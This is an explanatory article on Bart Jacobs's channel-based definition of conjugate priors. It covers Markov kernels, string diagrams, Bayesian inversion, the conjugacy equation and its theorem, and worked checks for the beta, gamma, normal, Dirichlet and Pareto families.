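# Bart Jacobs's channel-based account of conjugate priors

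## What is a conjugate prior, and what is a channel?

In Bayesian statistics, a conjugate prior is a prior distribution that belongs to the same family as the posterior it leads to. A statistician who uses one can update a few parameters after each observation instead of recomputing the whole distribution. Exact general definitions of conjugate priors are harder to find than catalogues of them. Bart Jacobs, a computer scientist at Radboud University, gives one in *A channel-based perspective on conjugate priors*, published in *Mathematical Structures in Computer Science* in 2020. His definition uses channels, which are functions that send each input to a probability distribution over outputs. The 2017 preprint, under the same title, has an additional section that restates conjugacy in the language of logic.

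### A coin of unknown bias

Suppose a coin has an unknown bias r, the probability that it lands heads. A Bayesian describes her uncertainty about r with a probability density, which is a curve over the interval from 0 to 1. The area under the curve between any two points is the probability that r lies between them. If she treats all biases alike before the first toss, her curve is flat, with height 1.

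To update by Bayes' rule, she multiplies the height of the curve at each r by the probability of the observation if r were the true bias. Then she rescales the curve so that its area is 1 again. A head has probability r, so after one head the flat curve becomes r, which has area 1/2, and rescaling gives 2r. If three tails follow, each multiplies the curve by 1 − r, and the rescaled curve is 20r(1 − r)³. Her average estimate of the bias starts at 1/2, rises to 2/3 after the head and falls to 1/3 after the three tails.

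All of these curves belong to the beta family. For positive numbers α and β, the distribution Beta(α, β) has the density

x^(α−1) · (1 − x)^(β−1) / B(α, β),

where B(α, β) is the constant that makes the area 1. The flat prior is Beta(1, 1), the curve after one head is Beta(2, 1), and the curve after the three tails is Beta(2, 4). So there is a shortcut: add one to α for a head and one to β for a tail. Statisticians call r the parameter, since it is the unknown quantity, and they call α and β hyperparameters, since these only pick out one prior from the family. Because the shortcut always works, the beta family is conjugate to the coin toss.

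The shortcut avoids the rescaling, which requires an integral over all possible parameter values. Fink (1997), in *A Compendium of Conjugate Priors*, considers that integral the main practical difficulty in applying Bayes' rule, since many combinations of prior and model have no closed formula for it. Before computers were cheap, researchers looked for pairs that do have one. Numerical methods later replaced much of this work, though in 1997 they could still take a lot of supercomputer time. Fink recommended conjugate priors for checking numerical methods and for problems with too many dimensions to compute otherwise. He also required the family of priors to be flexible enough to express what the experimenter believes, which algebra cannot guarantee.

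### From "closed under sampling" to a definition

Fink credits the idea to Howard Raiffa and Robert Schlaifer of Harvard Business School, who formalised conjugate families in their 1961 book *Applied Statistical Decision Theory*. In his memoir *Decision Analysis*, Raiffa says the book showed that "Bayesianism can be made operational". At the time, this still had to be shown. Raiffa recalled in an interview with the statistician Stephen Fienberg that he had probably never heard the word Bayes in his year of studying statistics at Michigan. In *The Early Statistical Years* (2008), Fienberg credits the book with a large part in the Bayesian revival of the 1960s.

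Their recipe starts from the likelihood, which is the probability of the data as a function of the parameter. For n tosses with k heads in a stated order, the likelihood is r^k · (1 − r)^(n−k). Replacing the two counts in the exponents with free numbers and rescaling gives the beta family. Fink explains that the recipe works whenever a fixed number of summaries can replace a data set of any size, as the counts of heads and tails do here. Under some regularity conditions, only exponential families have such summaries. These are models whose probabilities, in suitable coordinates, have the form exp(θ·x − M(θ)) relative to a fixed background measure, where θ is the parameter and M(θ) makes the total equal 1. Examples include coin tosses, Poisson counts and normal measurements with known variance.

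Raiffa and Schlaifer called a conjugate family "closed under sampling", meaning that updating any member of the family on data gives another member. In *Conjugate Priors for Exponential Families*, Diaconis and Ylvisaker (1979) pointed out that this condition rules out very little. Suppose every beta density is multiplied by the same positive, bounded, measurable function g on the unit interval and then rescaled. Updating on k heads in n tosses leaves g unchanged and changes α to α + k and β to β + n − k, just as it does for the original beta densities. The new family is therefore also closed under sampling, and so is the enormous family that combines the new families for every such g.

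Diaconis and Ylvisaker looked for a property that would single out the priors people actually use, and found it in the posterior expectation. With a Beta(α, β) prior, the expected bias after k heads in n tosses is (α + k)/(α + β + n), a linear function of k. They proved that, under regularity conditions, the usual conjugate prior of an exponential family always gives a linear posterior expectation of this kind. They also proved the converse for models whose observations fill at least an open region, where only the usual prior gives a linear expectation. The converse is harder for discrete data because, for a fixed number n of tosses, linearity constrains only the first n + 1 moments of the prior (the averages of r, r² and so on). A prior outside the beta family can therefore also give a linear expectation if those moments match a beta prior's.

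Diaconis and Ylvisaker showed that defining conjugacy by closure admits too much, whereas Jacobs objects that textbooks seldom make clear what is supposed to be closed. By his account, Ethem Alpaydin's machine learning textbook gives an example and remarks that the posterior "has the same form as the prior". Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig use the term only in connection with an example. Christopher Bishop gives conjugate priors their own section but says only that they lead to "the same functional form". A reader can recognise a beta density from such a description, but it doesn't specify what counts as a form, what labels the members of the family, or whether the rule for changing the labels is part of the notion. Jacobs thinks the rule is essential, so for him conjugacy involves a structure (an explicit function that computes the new hyperparameters) as well as a closure property.

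He makes one exception for Definition 5.6 in José Bernardo and Adrian Smith's *Bayesian Theory*, which treats the prior family as a conditional distribution given its hyperparameters, and the model as another given the parameter. Jacobs concedes that this comes close to his own definition and contains essentially the same formula for the posterior, but he finds it insufficiently abstract. That criticism is fair, and it means that his paper's novelty lies less in the formula than in the more abstract setting he gives it. His definition makes conjugacy precise but not narrower. It does not exclude the distorted beta families either, since their hyperparameters follow the same rule as those of the ordinary beta family.

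### States and channels

Jacobs takes his vocabulary from the theory of programming languages, where a program transforms states. In probability, a state is a distribution on a set. In *The Logical Essentials of Bayesian Reasoning*, Jacobs and Zanasi (2018) justify the word by noting that distributions express knowledge of some state of affairs and that running a probabilistic program changes them.

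A channel d from a set X to a set O is a function that sends each element x of X to a state d(x) on O. The number d(x)(y) is the probability of y given x, which most textbooks write as P(y | x). Probability theorists also call a channel a Markov kernel. Between finite sets, it is a table of probabilities in which every row adds up to 1.

The coin example uses two channels. Beta sends a pair (α, β) to a distribution over biases, and Flip sends a bias r to a distribution over faces, with probability r for heads and 1 − r for tails. Flip takes as input the biases that Beta's distributions range over, so the two form a chain P → X → O, from hyperparameters through parameters to observations. Jacobs writes c for the channel from P to X and d for the channel from X to O, and he defines conjugacy as an equation between channels built from c, d and a function that updates hyperparameters.

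A smaller case makes the arithmetic visible. Let X contain two coins, a fair one and a loaded one, and let the model d be this table:

| | head | tail |
|---|---|---|
| fair coin | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| loaded coin | 0.9 | 0.1 |

Someone draws a coin from a bag in which three quarters of the coins are fair. The bag is a state ω on X, with ω(fair) = 0.75 and ω(loaded) = 0.25. Transforming ω by d gives a state on the faces, written d ≫ ω:

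(d ≫ ω)(y) = Σₓ ω(x) · d(x)(y).

For heads this is 0.75 × 0.5 + 0.25 × 0.9 = 0.6, so tails has probability 0.4. This operation, state transformation, predicts an observation from a distribution over its causes. Jacobs and Zanasi use it on a medical example in which an eighth of the population has low blood pressure, half has medium and three eighths has high. A disease affects 5, 10 and 15 per cent of these groups respectively, which gives an overall rate of 11.25 per cent.

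Composition applies the same sum to every input of an earlier channel. Add a second bag, in which only a quarter of the coins are fair, and let the channel c send each bag to its mixture of coins. The composite channel d ∘ c ("d after c") goes straight from bags to faces:

(d ∘ c)(p)(y) = Σₓ c(p)(x) · d(x)(y).

It sends the first bag to heads with probability 0.6, as before, and the second to heads with probability 0.25 × 0.5 + 0.75 × 0.9 = 0.8. For finite sets, this is ordinary matrix multiplication. In the continuous case, an integral replaces the sum. For example, under the flat prior, the probability that the next toss of the unknown coin gives heads is the integral of r from 0 to 1, which is 1/2.

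### Copying, and how to read a string diagram

Bayesian reasoning often needs the same value twice, for example once as an input to the model and once as the thing to infer. The copy channel provides both by sending x to the pair (x, x) with probability 1. When a process is random, copying its input can give a different result from copying its output. If we toss a fair coin once and copy the result, we get head–head or tail–tail, each with probability 1/2. If we instead copy the coin and toss both copies, all four pairs are possible, each with probability 1/4.

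Jacobs calls a channel deterministic when copying its output gives the same result as copying its input and applying the channel to both copies. Ordinary functions are deterministic, since a function such as "add one to α" always gives the same answer for the same input. A coin toss is not, because two tosses can give different results. A state that puts all its probability on a single point, such as the fixed hyperparameters (2, 4), is also deterministic.

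A string diagram is a drawing of such processes. In Jacobs's diagrams, information flows from bottom to top. A box is a channel, with its input wire below and its output wire above. A triangle with a wire coming out of it is a state. Joining the output wire of one box to the input wire of the box above it composes the two channels. Boxes side by side act independently, so their probabilities multiply. A fork in a wire copies its value. Cho and Jacobs (2017), in *Disintegration and Bayesian Inversion via String Diagrams*, also use a symbol that ends a wire and discards its value, which is usually called summing it out.

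The diagrams are a rigorous notation. Cho and Jacobs cite a theorem of category theory, the branch of mathematics the diagrams come from, that lets one slide boxes and bend wires without changing the channel, as long as the connections stay the same. Copying has further rules, and determinism allows one to move a copy from one side of a box to the other.

### Bayesian inversion

A model runs from parameters to observations, and inference has to run the other way. Given a state ω on X and a channel d from X to O, a Bayesian inversion is a channel from O back to X, which Jacobs writes d†_ω. He defines it through the joint distribution, which gives the probability of each pair (x, y). There are two ways to produce such pairs. One is to draw x from ω, copy it, keep one copy and put the other through d. The other is to draw y from the predicted state d ≫ ω, copy it, keep one copy and put the other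 through the inversion. The channel d†_ω is an inversion when both procedures give the same joint distribution. In the discrete case this means

ω(x) · d(x)(y) = (d ≫ ω)(y) · d†_ω(y)(x) for every x and y.

Dividing by the total probability of y gives Bayes' rule in its familiar form:

d†_ω(y)(x) = ω(x) · d(x)(y) / Σ_z ω(z) · d(z)(y).

For the first bag, a head changes the probability of the fair coin from 0.75 to 0.375/0.6 = 0.625, and a tail changes it to 0.375/0.4 = 0.9375. Neither posterior matches the mixture in either bag, so neither bag's label describes the observer's updated belief. The family of two bags is therefore not conjugate to the toss.

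The division is undefined when y has total probability zero. Both sides of the joint equation are then zero whatever the inversion does at y, so its value there can be any state on X. Cho and Jacobs treat this as a minor matter in discrete probability, because an inversion always exists and two inversions can differ only at observations that have probability zero.

When y is a continuous observation, such as a measurement on the real line, each exact value typically has probability zero, so we cannot divide by its probability. The equation must instead require that the two procedures give the same probability that x lies in A and y in B, for every measurable set A of parameters and B of observations. For a single set A, measure theory guarantees a suitable posterior probability as a function of y, but its values are not determined on some set of observations of probability zero. There can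 be uncountably many sets A, each with its own exceptions. On some spaces, no choice of values gives a genuine distribution over parameters for almost every y, so no inversion exists.

One remedy is to restrict the spaces to standard Borel spaces, whose measurable sets have the same structure as those of a Borel subset of the real line. Intervals, finite sets and Euclidean space are all examples. Countably many sets determine a distribution on such a space, and countably many exceptions of probability zero still have probability zero together. Cho and Jacobs use a standard theorem to show that inversions exist when the spaces are standard Borel. Only the parameter space, which the inversion maps into, has to be standard Borel. The inversion is still unique only up to a set of observations of probability zero.

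The remedy that Jacobs uses in his calculations is more concrete. A density channel, or "pdf-channel" in his paper, is a channel that has a probability density u(x, y) in y for each x. If the prior has density f, the posterior density at x is

f(x) · u(x, y) / ∫ f(z) · u(z, y) dz

wherever the integral is positive, and any fixed state will do for the remaining values of y. The same formula covers discrete observations, with the probability of y given x in the role of u(x, y). For the coin with a flat prior and one head, f is 1 and u is r, so the integral is 1/2 and the posterior density is 2r, which is Beta(2, 1).

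## What equation defines a conjugate prior, and why does it give the posterior?

Jacobs starts from two composable channels, a prior family c from P to X and a model d from X to O. For each hyperparameter p, there are two ways to produce a parameter x and an observation y. One is to draw x from c(p) and then y from d(x). The other is to draw y from the predictive distribution (d ∘ c)(p), update the hyperparameter to h(p, y) using a function h from P × O to P, and then draw x from c(h(p, y)). Jacobs calls c a conjugate prior to d if some h makes the two joint distributions agree for every p, and he calls this h the parameter translation function.

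In symbols, the equation is

⟨id, d⟩ ∘ c = ((c ∘ h) ⊗ id) ∘ ⟨id, copy ∘ d ∘ c⟩.

Angle brackets copy the input and apply one channel to each copy, ⊗ puts two channels side by side, and id leaves a value unchanged. The channels on each side of the equation apply from right to left. On the left, c turns p into x, and ⟨id, d⟩ keeps one copy of x and generates y from the other. On the right, the angle brackets keep p, generate y and copy it. Then h takes p and one copy of y, c turns the result into x, and the other copy of y is output alongside x.

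For discrete parameters and observations, the equation becomes

c(p)(x) · d(x)(y) = (d ∘ c)(p)(y) · c(h(p, y))(x) for every p, x and y.

The channel c occurs twice on the right, once inside the prediction and once after h. In *A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle*, Baltieri, Biehl, Capucci and colleagues (2025) point to this repetition as the formal version of the textbook phrase "in the same family". The same c maps the old hyperparameter to the prior and the new one to the posterior. A family is the set of distributions that c produces from the hyperparameters in P, regardless of the shape of their formulas.

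### Checking the equation with densities

Suppose c and d are density channels, with densities u(p, x) and v(x, y). The two joint distributions agree if they give the same probability to x lying in M and y lying in N, for all measurable sets M and N. Write q(p, y) for the predictive density at y, which is the integral of u(p, z) · v(z, y) over all z. Jacobs shows that it is enough to take each y separately and check that both sides of the following equation have the same integral over x in M, for every M:

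u(p, x) · v(x, y) = q(p, y) · u(h(p, y), x).

The last factor is the density of the new prior. Dividing by q(p, y), where it is positive, gives

u(h(p, y), x) = u(p, x) · v(x, y) / q(p, y).

This is Bayes' rule, with a member of the family as the posterior. When observations are continuous, checking every y is slightly more than the definition requires, because two functions of y can differ on a set of measure zero and still have the same integral over every N.

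For the coin, let i be 1 for a head and 0 for a tail, so that the probability of i given the bias x is x^i · (1 − x)^(1−i). The translation function is h(α, β, i) = (α + i, β + 1 − i). Multiplying the Beta(α, β) density by the probability of i gives

x^(α+i−1) · (1 − x)^(β−i) / B(α, β).

Since B is the integral of such a product of powers, the area under this curve is B(α + i, β + 1 − i) / B(α, β), which is the predictive probability of i. The density of the new prior is

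x^(α+i−1) · (1 − x)^(β−i) / B(α + i, β + 1 − i).

Multiplying this density by the predictive probability cancels B(α + i, β + 1 − i) and gives the first expression again. Jacobs observes that the checks for other standard families work the same way, by moving powers and normalisation constants from one factor to another.

With numbers, take Beta(2, 1), whose density is 2x. For a head, the equation becomes

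2x · x = (2/3) · 3x²,

where 2/3 is the predictive probability of a head and 3x² is the density of Beta(3, 1). For a tail it becomes

2x · (1 − x) = (1/3) · 6x(1 − x),

where 6x(1 − x) is the density of Beta(2, 2).

If h added two to α after a head, the equation would not hold, because the right side would be (2/3) · 4x³ rather than 2x². The usual rule is the only one that works for this family, because both faces always have positive probability and different pairs (α, β) give different distributions.

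P must also contain every updated hyperparameter. Jacobs introduces the beta channel for all positive real hyperparameters but does his check with positive whole numbers. Both sets work, because adding one to a member of either set gives another member. A family that capped α at 10 would not be conjugate to the coin toss, because a head at α = 10 would raise α to 11.

### The theorem and its proof

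The main result in Jacobs's paper, Theorem 6.3, is that if c and d are a conjugate pair with translation function h, then for every deterministic state p on P, the channel that sends y to c(h(p, y)) is a Bayesian inversion of d for the prior c ≫ p. So translating the hyperparameter gives a correct posterior.

The proof attaches p to the bottom of the diagrams for both sides of the conjugacy equation. On the left, p goes through c to give the prior c ≫ p. A fork then copies x, and one copy goes through d. The result is the left side of the Bayesian inversion equation, with c ≫ p in place of ω.

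On the right, a fork copies the hyperparameter. One copy goes through c and d to produce an observation, and the other goes to h. Because p is deterministic, copying it gives the same result as using the state p twice, so we can remove the fork and draw two separate triangles. The p below c and d now gives the predicted state d ≫ (c ≫ p). The p next to h is a fixed input, which leaves h followed by c as a channel from O to X. The whole diagram now samples y from the predicted state, keeps one copy and sends the other through c ∘ h(p, −). This is the right side of the Bayesian inversion equation, which completes the proof.

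The condition that p is deterministic is necessary. Suppose someone tosses a fair coin to choose between the hyperparameter pairs (2, 1) and (1, 2). The average of the densities 2x and 2(1 − x) is 1, so her overall prior is flat, and after a head her posterior should be 2x. If she translates each pair and keeps the weights equal, she gets the average of Beta(3, 1) and Beta(2, 2), which is 3x − 1.5x². This is wrong because the head is also evidence about which pair she chose. A head has probability 2/3 under (2, 1) and 1/3 under (1, 2), so these should be the new weights, and they give 2/3 · 3x² + 1/3 · 6x(1 − x) = 2x. The conjugacy equation accounts for this because its fork uses the same randomly chosen pair for the prediction and the update. With two independent choices instead of the fork, the prediction would no longer depend on the pair being updated.

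For probability measures, Corollary 6.4 also gives the converse. Each element of P counts as a deterministic state, and two channels out of P are equal if they agree at every element. So if h is a measurable function and c(h(p, −)) is a Bayesian inversion of d for the prior c(p), for every p, then c is conjugate to d via h. In this setting the equation therefore holds exactly when the family contains the posteriors and h gives their parameters. The corollary also supports Jacobs's confidence that the equation holds for the standard examples he did not check, because a catalogue entry with a correct posterior and a rule for its hyperparameters already provides what the corollary requires.

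Jacobs opens his paper by calling the theorem "mathematically trivial", though he adds that this is not entirely trivial to see. He sees his contribution as the framework and definition that make the proof short. This seems right, because the conjugacy equation is the equation for Bayesian inversion imposed at every hyperparameter, with the added condition that the posteriors come from c. Because the theorem is so close to the definition, it provides little independent evidence for that definition. Better evidence is that standard families satisfy the equation with the update rules statisticians already use.

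The abstract proof uses only composition, parallel channels and copying, with no integrals, so it also works for other kinds of channel. Baltieri and colleagues, for example, describe channels that send each input to a non-empty set of possible outputs, without probabilities. Suppose x is a whole number from 1 to 6, a hyperparameter is a range such as 2–5, and the observation is whether x is at least 4. A "yes" narrows the range to 4–5, and a "no" narrows it to 2–3. These ranges are conjugate to the observation in Jacobs's sense, and his proof applies to them unchanged.

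### Observations of probability zero

As with Bayesian inversion, the discrete equation does not constrain the update after an observation of predictive probability zero. For example, if a prior puts all its probability on a two-headed coin and a tail comes up, the definition allows h to return any label. Virgo, Biehl and McGregor (2021), in *Interpreting Dynamical Systems as Bayesian Reasoners*, call such an observation "subjectively impossible", since someone with that prior is certain it will not happen, even though it may. They compare the freedom to choose any posterior with the rule in logic that anything follows from a contradiction. They also suggest stricter alternatives, such as leaving the posterior undefined or adding a condition that makes it meaningful.

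The beta family avoids the problem because its predictive probability of a head, α/(α + β), is never 0 or 1. With continuous observations the problem is unavoidable, though usually harmless. Suppose a normal prior is conjugate to a noisy measurement, and h is changed so that a reading of exactly 0 always gives a normal distribution centred on 1,000. The equation still holds, because that exact reading has probability zero. Virgo (2023), in *Unifilar Machines and the Adjoint Structure of Bayesian Filtering*, therefore treats two update rules as equivalent if they differ only on observations of probability zero. Jacobs's definition instead uses one specified function h, which can include arbitrary updates like this one.

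### Families that satisfy the equation too easily

The definition also admits families that don't make the posterior easier to compute. Suppose P is the set of all probability distributions on X, c draws a parameter from the distribution it receives, and h is Bayes' rule. The conjugacy equation then holds for every model whose posteriors exist and depend measurably on the prior and the observation. Geyer (2023), in *Stat 5421 Lecture Notes*, makes the same point about conjugacy in general and says the real question is whether a more tractable family exists.

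In Virgo's account, every other conjugate family for the same model maps into this largest one, by sending each hyperparameter to the distribution it labels. Translating the hyperparameter and then looking up its distribution gives the same result as looking up the distribution first and then applying Bayes' rule, except on observations of probability zero. Hyperparameters thus let one apply Bayes' rule by working on labels, but in the largest family each label is the whole distribution, so the labels save no work.

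At the other extreme, let P be X itself, let c(p) be the point mass at p, and let h(p, y) = p. Someone with this prior is certain of the parameter before seeing any data. Drawing x first gives x = p and then a y from d(p), and drawing y first gives the same joint distribution. The point masses are therefore conjugate to every model, and their update rule is trivial to compute. The rule is correct, since Bayes' rule also leaves a point-mass prior unchanged. But the family is useless for learning from data, and it would fail Fink's requirement of flexibility.

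There are also conjugate families between these extremes, and we can build one from any single prior when the observations are discrete. Use finite sequences of observations as hyperparameters, let c send each sequence to the posterior after it, and let h add the latest observation to the end. For the fair and loaded coins, the counts of heads and tails are enough. If the first bag is the starting prior, then after a heads and b tails the odds of the fair coin against the loaded one are

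3 · (5/9)^a · 5^b.

This larger family is conjugate to the toss, although the two bags alone were not, and it follows the same counting rule as the beta family. Geyer uses a similar idea to justify the usual conjugate priors of exponential families. If one starts from a flat prior, every later posterior belongs to the usual family, so its members can express what someone has learned from data. He concedes that the argument depends on starting from a flat prior.

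Limiting the size of P would not be enough to exclude the family of all distributions. If X is a standard Borel space, so is the set of all distributions on X, and a measurable code can therefore represent each distribution as a single real number. The resulting family has one real hyperparameter and still satisfies the equation, although its h would be impractical to compute with. A useful restriction would have to limit how hard c and h are to compute.

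These requirements are separate, because h can be simple while c is not. In an exponential family, the usual conjugate prior has a density proportional to exp(η·θ − ν · M(θ)), and an observation y changes the hyperparameters (η, ν) to (η + y, ν + 1). Geyer points out that the constant that makes this density integrate to 1 generally has no simple formula. Statisticians may therefore need simulation to calculate quantities from the posterior, even though they can find its hyperparameters by addition.

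Jacobs says that his paper is about what it means to have conjugate priors and offers no new perspective on how to find them, so none of this contradicts him. But he also says that the power of the approach lies in recomputing parameters instead of updating entire states, which his definition does not guarantee. In the family of all distributions, h does exactly the updating that he hopes to avoid. Virgo and colleagues call it "somewhat nontrivial" to find a prior family, a model and an update rule that satisfy the equation. That is true of useful examples, which a statistician still has to find by studying the likelihood, as Raiffa and Schlaifer did.

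## How do the standard families fit, and when can updates be combined?

After the example of a single coin toss, Jacobs covers the other standard conjugate pairs, giving the two channels and the update function h for each. The conjugacy equation contains a prediction and an updated prior, so one numerical example can check both.

### Counting heads and counting events

Suppose an observation is the number of heads in n tosses instead of a single face. The prior family is still Beta. The model is now the binomial channel, which sends a bias x to i heads with probability C(n, i) · x^i · (1 − x)^(n−i), where C(n, i) is the number of orders in which i heads can occur. The update function is

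h(α, β, i) = (α + i, β + n − i).

Start from Beta(2, 3), whose density is 12x(1 − x)², and observe 7 heads in 10 tosses. The new prior is Beta(9, 6), with density 18,018x⁸(1 − x)⁵. Since C(10, 7) is 120, the conjugacy equation becomes

12x(1 − x)² · 120x⁷(1 − x)³ = (80/1001) · 18,018x⁸(1 − x)⁵,

and both sides equal 1,440x⁸(1 − x)⁵. The predictive probability of 7 heads is therefore 80/1001, or about 0.08. Statisticians call this predictive distribution the beta-binomial, and in Jacobs's terms it is just the composite of the two channels. It is more spread out than a binomial distribution, because it averages over biases. A coin known to have bias 2/5, the mean of Beta(2, 3), would give 7 heads with probability of only about 0.042. The factor 120 matters for the prediction but not for the posterior, since it is the same for every bias.

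The gamma family does the same job for events that occur at an unknown average rate x, such as calls to a switchboard. The Poisson channel sends x to k calls in an hour with probability e^(−x) · x^k / k!. The gamma prior has density β^α · x^(α−1) · e^(−βx) / Γ(α), where Γ(α) is (α − 1)! for whole numbers, and

h(α, β, k) = (α + k, β + 1).

So α accumulates calls and β accumulates hours. Three calls in an hour turn Gam(2, 1) into Gam(5, 2), and the expected rate α/β rises from 2 to 2.5. The review *The Bayesian Way* (2025) explains the new rate as an average of the prior mean and the observed mean, weighted by the prior β and the number of hours, which are both 1 here. The composite channel is a negative binomial distribution, and under the Gam(2, 1) prior the probability of three calls was 1/8.

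### Measurements with known noise

In the normal example, x is a quantity on the real line, the prior has mean μ and standard deviation σ, and an instrument adds normal noise with a known standard deviation ν. A reading y changes the hyperparameters to

h(μ, σ, y) = ((μν² + yσ²)/(ν² + σ²), νσ/√(ν² + σ²)).

With μ = 0, σ = 1, ν = 1 and a reading of 2, the new mean is 1 and the new standard deviation is 1/√2. The mean moves halfway to the reading because the prior and the instrument are equally precise. In terms of precision, which is 1 divided by the variance, the second component of h adds the instrument's precision to the prior's, so the gain is the same whatever the reading. The composite of the two channels is again normal, with mean μ and variance σ² + ν².

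Jacobs types the readings in this example as positive real numbers, which must be a slip. Normal noise can push a reading below zero for any x, so the observation space has to be the whole real line. Discarding negative readings and rescaling the model would not fix the problem, because the rescaling factor would depend on x and the posterior would no longer be normal.

All of these models are exponential families, but the definition doesn't require that. *The Bayesian Way* includes an example where observations are uniformly distributed between 0 and an unknown limit x. The conjugate prior is a Pareto distribution, with density a · b^a / x^(a+1) for x ≥ b, and the parameter update is h(a, b, y) = (a + 1, max(b, y)). An observation of 5 takes (2, 3) to (3, 5), since the limit can't be below 5. The usual restriction to exponential families doesn't apply here because the range of possible observations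 depends on the parameter.

### Several outcomes and the Pólya urn

The Dirichlet family extends the beta family from two outcomes to n. Each Dirichlet distribution is over lists of probabilities (x₁, …, xₙ) that add up to 1, and its density is proportional to the product of the powers xᵢ^(αᵢ−1). Jacobs calls the model "multinomial", a term most statisticians use for the counts from several draws. His channel makes a single draw from the n outcomes, so h adds one to the hyperparameter αᵢ when outcome i occurs.

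The update extends easily to counts. In *Sufficient Statistics and Split Idempotents in Discrete Probability Theory*, Jacobs (2022) defines a multinomial channel that sends a distribution to the counts from K independent draws. *A survey on Bayesian inference for Gaussian mixture model* (2021) proves that the update for this model adds the list of counts to the hyperparameters, so (1, 1, 1) with counts (3, 0, 2) becomes (4, 1, 3).

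The composite channel here is the Dirichlet-multinomial distribution, which also describes a process with no unknown probabilities in it. *Overdrawing Urns using Categories of Signed Probabilities* (2023) calls it the Pólya distribution and explains it with an urn: after each draw, the ball goes back together with a new ball of the same colour. Start with one ball each of red, green and blue. The sequence red, red, red, blue, blue has probability

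1/3 · 2/4 · 3/5 · 1/6 · 2/7 = 1/210.

Ten orders have the same counts, so (3, 0, 2) has probability 1/21, the same value that the composite channel gives for the prior (1, 1, 1). The urn's contents are the hyperparameters, and adding a ball applies h. One can therefore simulate the data by alternating predictions and updates, without choosing a value for the unknown probabilities.

### Applying h more than once

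The urn relies on repeated updates combining correctly, which is not part of the definition. For m observations, Jacobs replaces the model d with the channel ⟨d, …, d⟩, which makes m copies of x and sends each through d. The observations are independent once x is fixed, but not when x is uncertain. For example, under a flat prior on a coin's bias x, a head has probability 1/2, but two heads in a row have probability 1/3, the integral of x². The prior family c is conjugate to the new channel if some function hₘ from P × Oᵐ to P satisfies the conjugacy equation with ⟨d, …, d⟩ in place of d.

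Jacobs introduces hₘ as a separate function, but we can build it from h. Write p₁ for h(p, y₁) and use the density form of the conjugacy equation, where u is the density of the prior, v that of the model and q that of the prediction:

u(p, x) · v(x, y₁) = q(p, y₁) · u(p₁, x).

Multiply both sides by v(x, y₂). The right side now contains u(p₁, x) · v(x, y₂), and the conjugacy equation applies to it again, with p₁ as the old hyperparameter:

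u(p, x) · v(x, y₁) · v(x, y₂) = q(p, y₁) · q(p₁, y₂) · u(h(p₁, y₂), x).

Integrating over x shows that q(p, y₁) · q(p₁, y₂) is the predictive density of the pair (y₁, y₂), so this is the conjugacy equation for two observations, with h₂(p, y₁, y₂) = h(h(p, y₁), y₂). Repeating the step extends the result to any number of observations.

The order of the observations doesn't affect the posterior, because the left side multiplies the same factors in either order. It can affect the hyperparameter if two hyperparameters stand for the same distribution. This happens when the hyperparameters are whole sequences of observations, since head–tail and tail–head are then different hyperparameters for the same posterior.

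### How much of the data the update needs

For the coin, hₘ adds the number of heads to α and the number of tails to β, and ignores the order. Jacobs generalises this with his version of a sufficient statistic. It consists of a summary function tₘ from Oᵐ to a set Z for each m, and a single function k from P × Z to P, such that

hₘ(p, y₁, …, yₘ) = k(p, tₘ(y₁, …, yₘ)).

The set Z must be the same for every m, and the summary can't depend on p. For the coin, Z is the set of pairs of counts, and k adds the pair to (α, β). For Poisson counts and normal measurements, the summary is the sum of the observations and their number. Readings of 2 and 4 have the summary (6, 2), and with the normal prior above, k returns a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1/√3. Updating on one reading at a time gives the same result. The reading of 2 gives the mean of 1 and standard deviation of 1/√2 found earlier,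 and the reading of 4 then gives the final values.

Jacobs also proves that any other summary that ignores order and suffices for the update is a function of the two counts. This makes the counts the most detailed such summary. Statisticians usually want the least detailed one, and here the counts are that too, because any summary that suffices for the update determines the new hyperparameters, and subtracting the old ones gives the counts.

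The definition is rather permissive. Z could be the set of all finite sequences of observations, with a "summary" that leaves the data unchanged. Which summaries count as sufficient also depends on the prior family. If the priors are point masses, h never changes the hyperparameter, so a summary that discards all the data counts as sufficient, even though the tosses are evidence about the coin.

In 2022 Jacobs adopted a better definition from the mathematician Tobias Fritz. It refers only to the model: a summary is sufficient if some channel can regenerate the full data from it, with the right probabilities, without using the parameter. For instance, given two heads in three tosses of a coin, each of the three possible orders has probability 1/3 whatever the coin's bias. Jacobs proves that the counts are sufficient in this sense for independent draws from any discrete distribution.

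### Inverting a chain of channels

Repeated observations send copies of one parameter through channels side by side. A different question arises when the observer sees only the output of a further channel e, which takes the observation from d as its input. Bayesian inversions compose in the reverse order:

(e ∘ d)†_ω = d†_ω ∘ e†_(d ≫ ω).

One first infers the hidden intermediate value from the report, then infers the parameter from that value. Inverting e requires a prior on the intermediate values, obtained by pushing ω forward through d. Jacobs mentions this rule in passing. Smithe's *Bayesian Updates Compose Optically* (2020) proves it for discrete and continuous probability, with the usual exception for observations of probability zero.

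Braithwaite, Hedges and Smithe (2023), in *The Compositional Structure of Bayesian Inference*, compare the formula to the chain rule behind backpropagation, the method for training neural networks. In one of their examples, someone rolls an unseen die, and a device reports whether the result is even or odd but is wrong 10 per cent of the time. If the die is fair and the device reports "even", the result is even with probability 0.9. Each even face then has a third of that probability, or 0.3, and each odd face has 1/30. Applying Bayes' rule to the whole process gives the same numbers.

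Conjugacy sometimes still holds after a second channel is added. If e is an ordinary function and h depends on y only through e(y), then c is also conjugate to e ∘ d. In the discrete case, this follows from adding up the conjugacy equations for all observations y with the same e(y). The posterior is the same in each, so it factors out of the sum. The beta family is therefore conjugate to the binomial channel, since counting heads discards only the order of the tosses, which the update doesn't use. This argument doesn't apply to an unreliable report, which leaves the observer unsure which update to make.

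### A worked calculation: the misreported coin

Suppose a friend tosses a coin of unknown bias x and reports the face, but gets it wrong with probability 0.1. She reports a head with probability 0.9x + 0.1(1 − x) = 0.1 + 0.8x. Under the flat prior Beta(1, 1), a reported head has predictive probability 1/2, so the posterior density is

(0.1 + 0.8x)/(1/2) = 0.2 + 1.6x.

The chain rule gives the same answer in another form. The face was actually a head with probability 0.9, which would give Beta(2, 1), and a tail with probability 0.1, which would give Beta(1, 2). The posterior is the mixture 0.9 · 2x + 0.1 · 2(1 − x). This is not a beta distribution, because its density is 0.2 at x = 0 and 1.8 at x = 1, and the only beta density that is finite and positive at both ends is the flat one. The beta family is therefore not conjugate to the reported toss.

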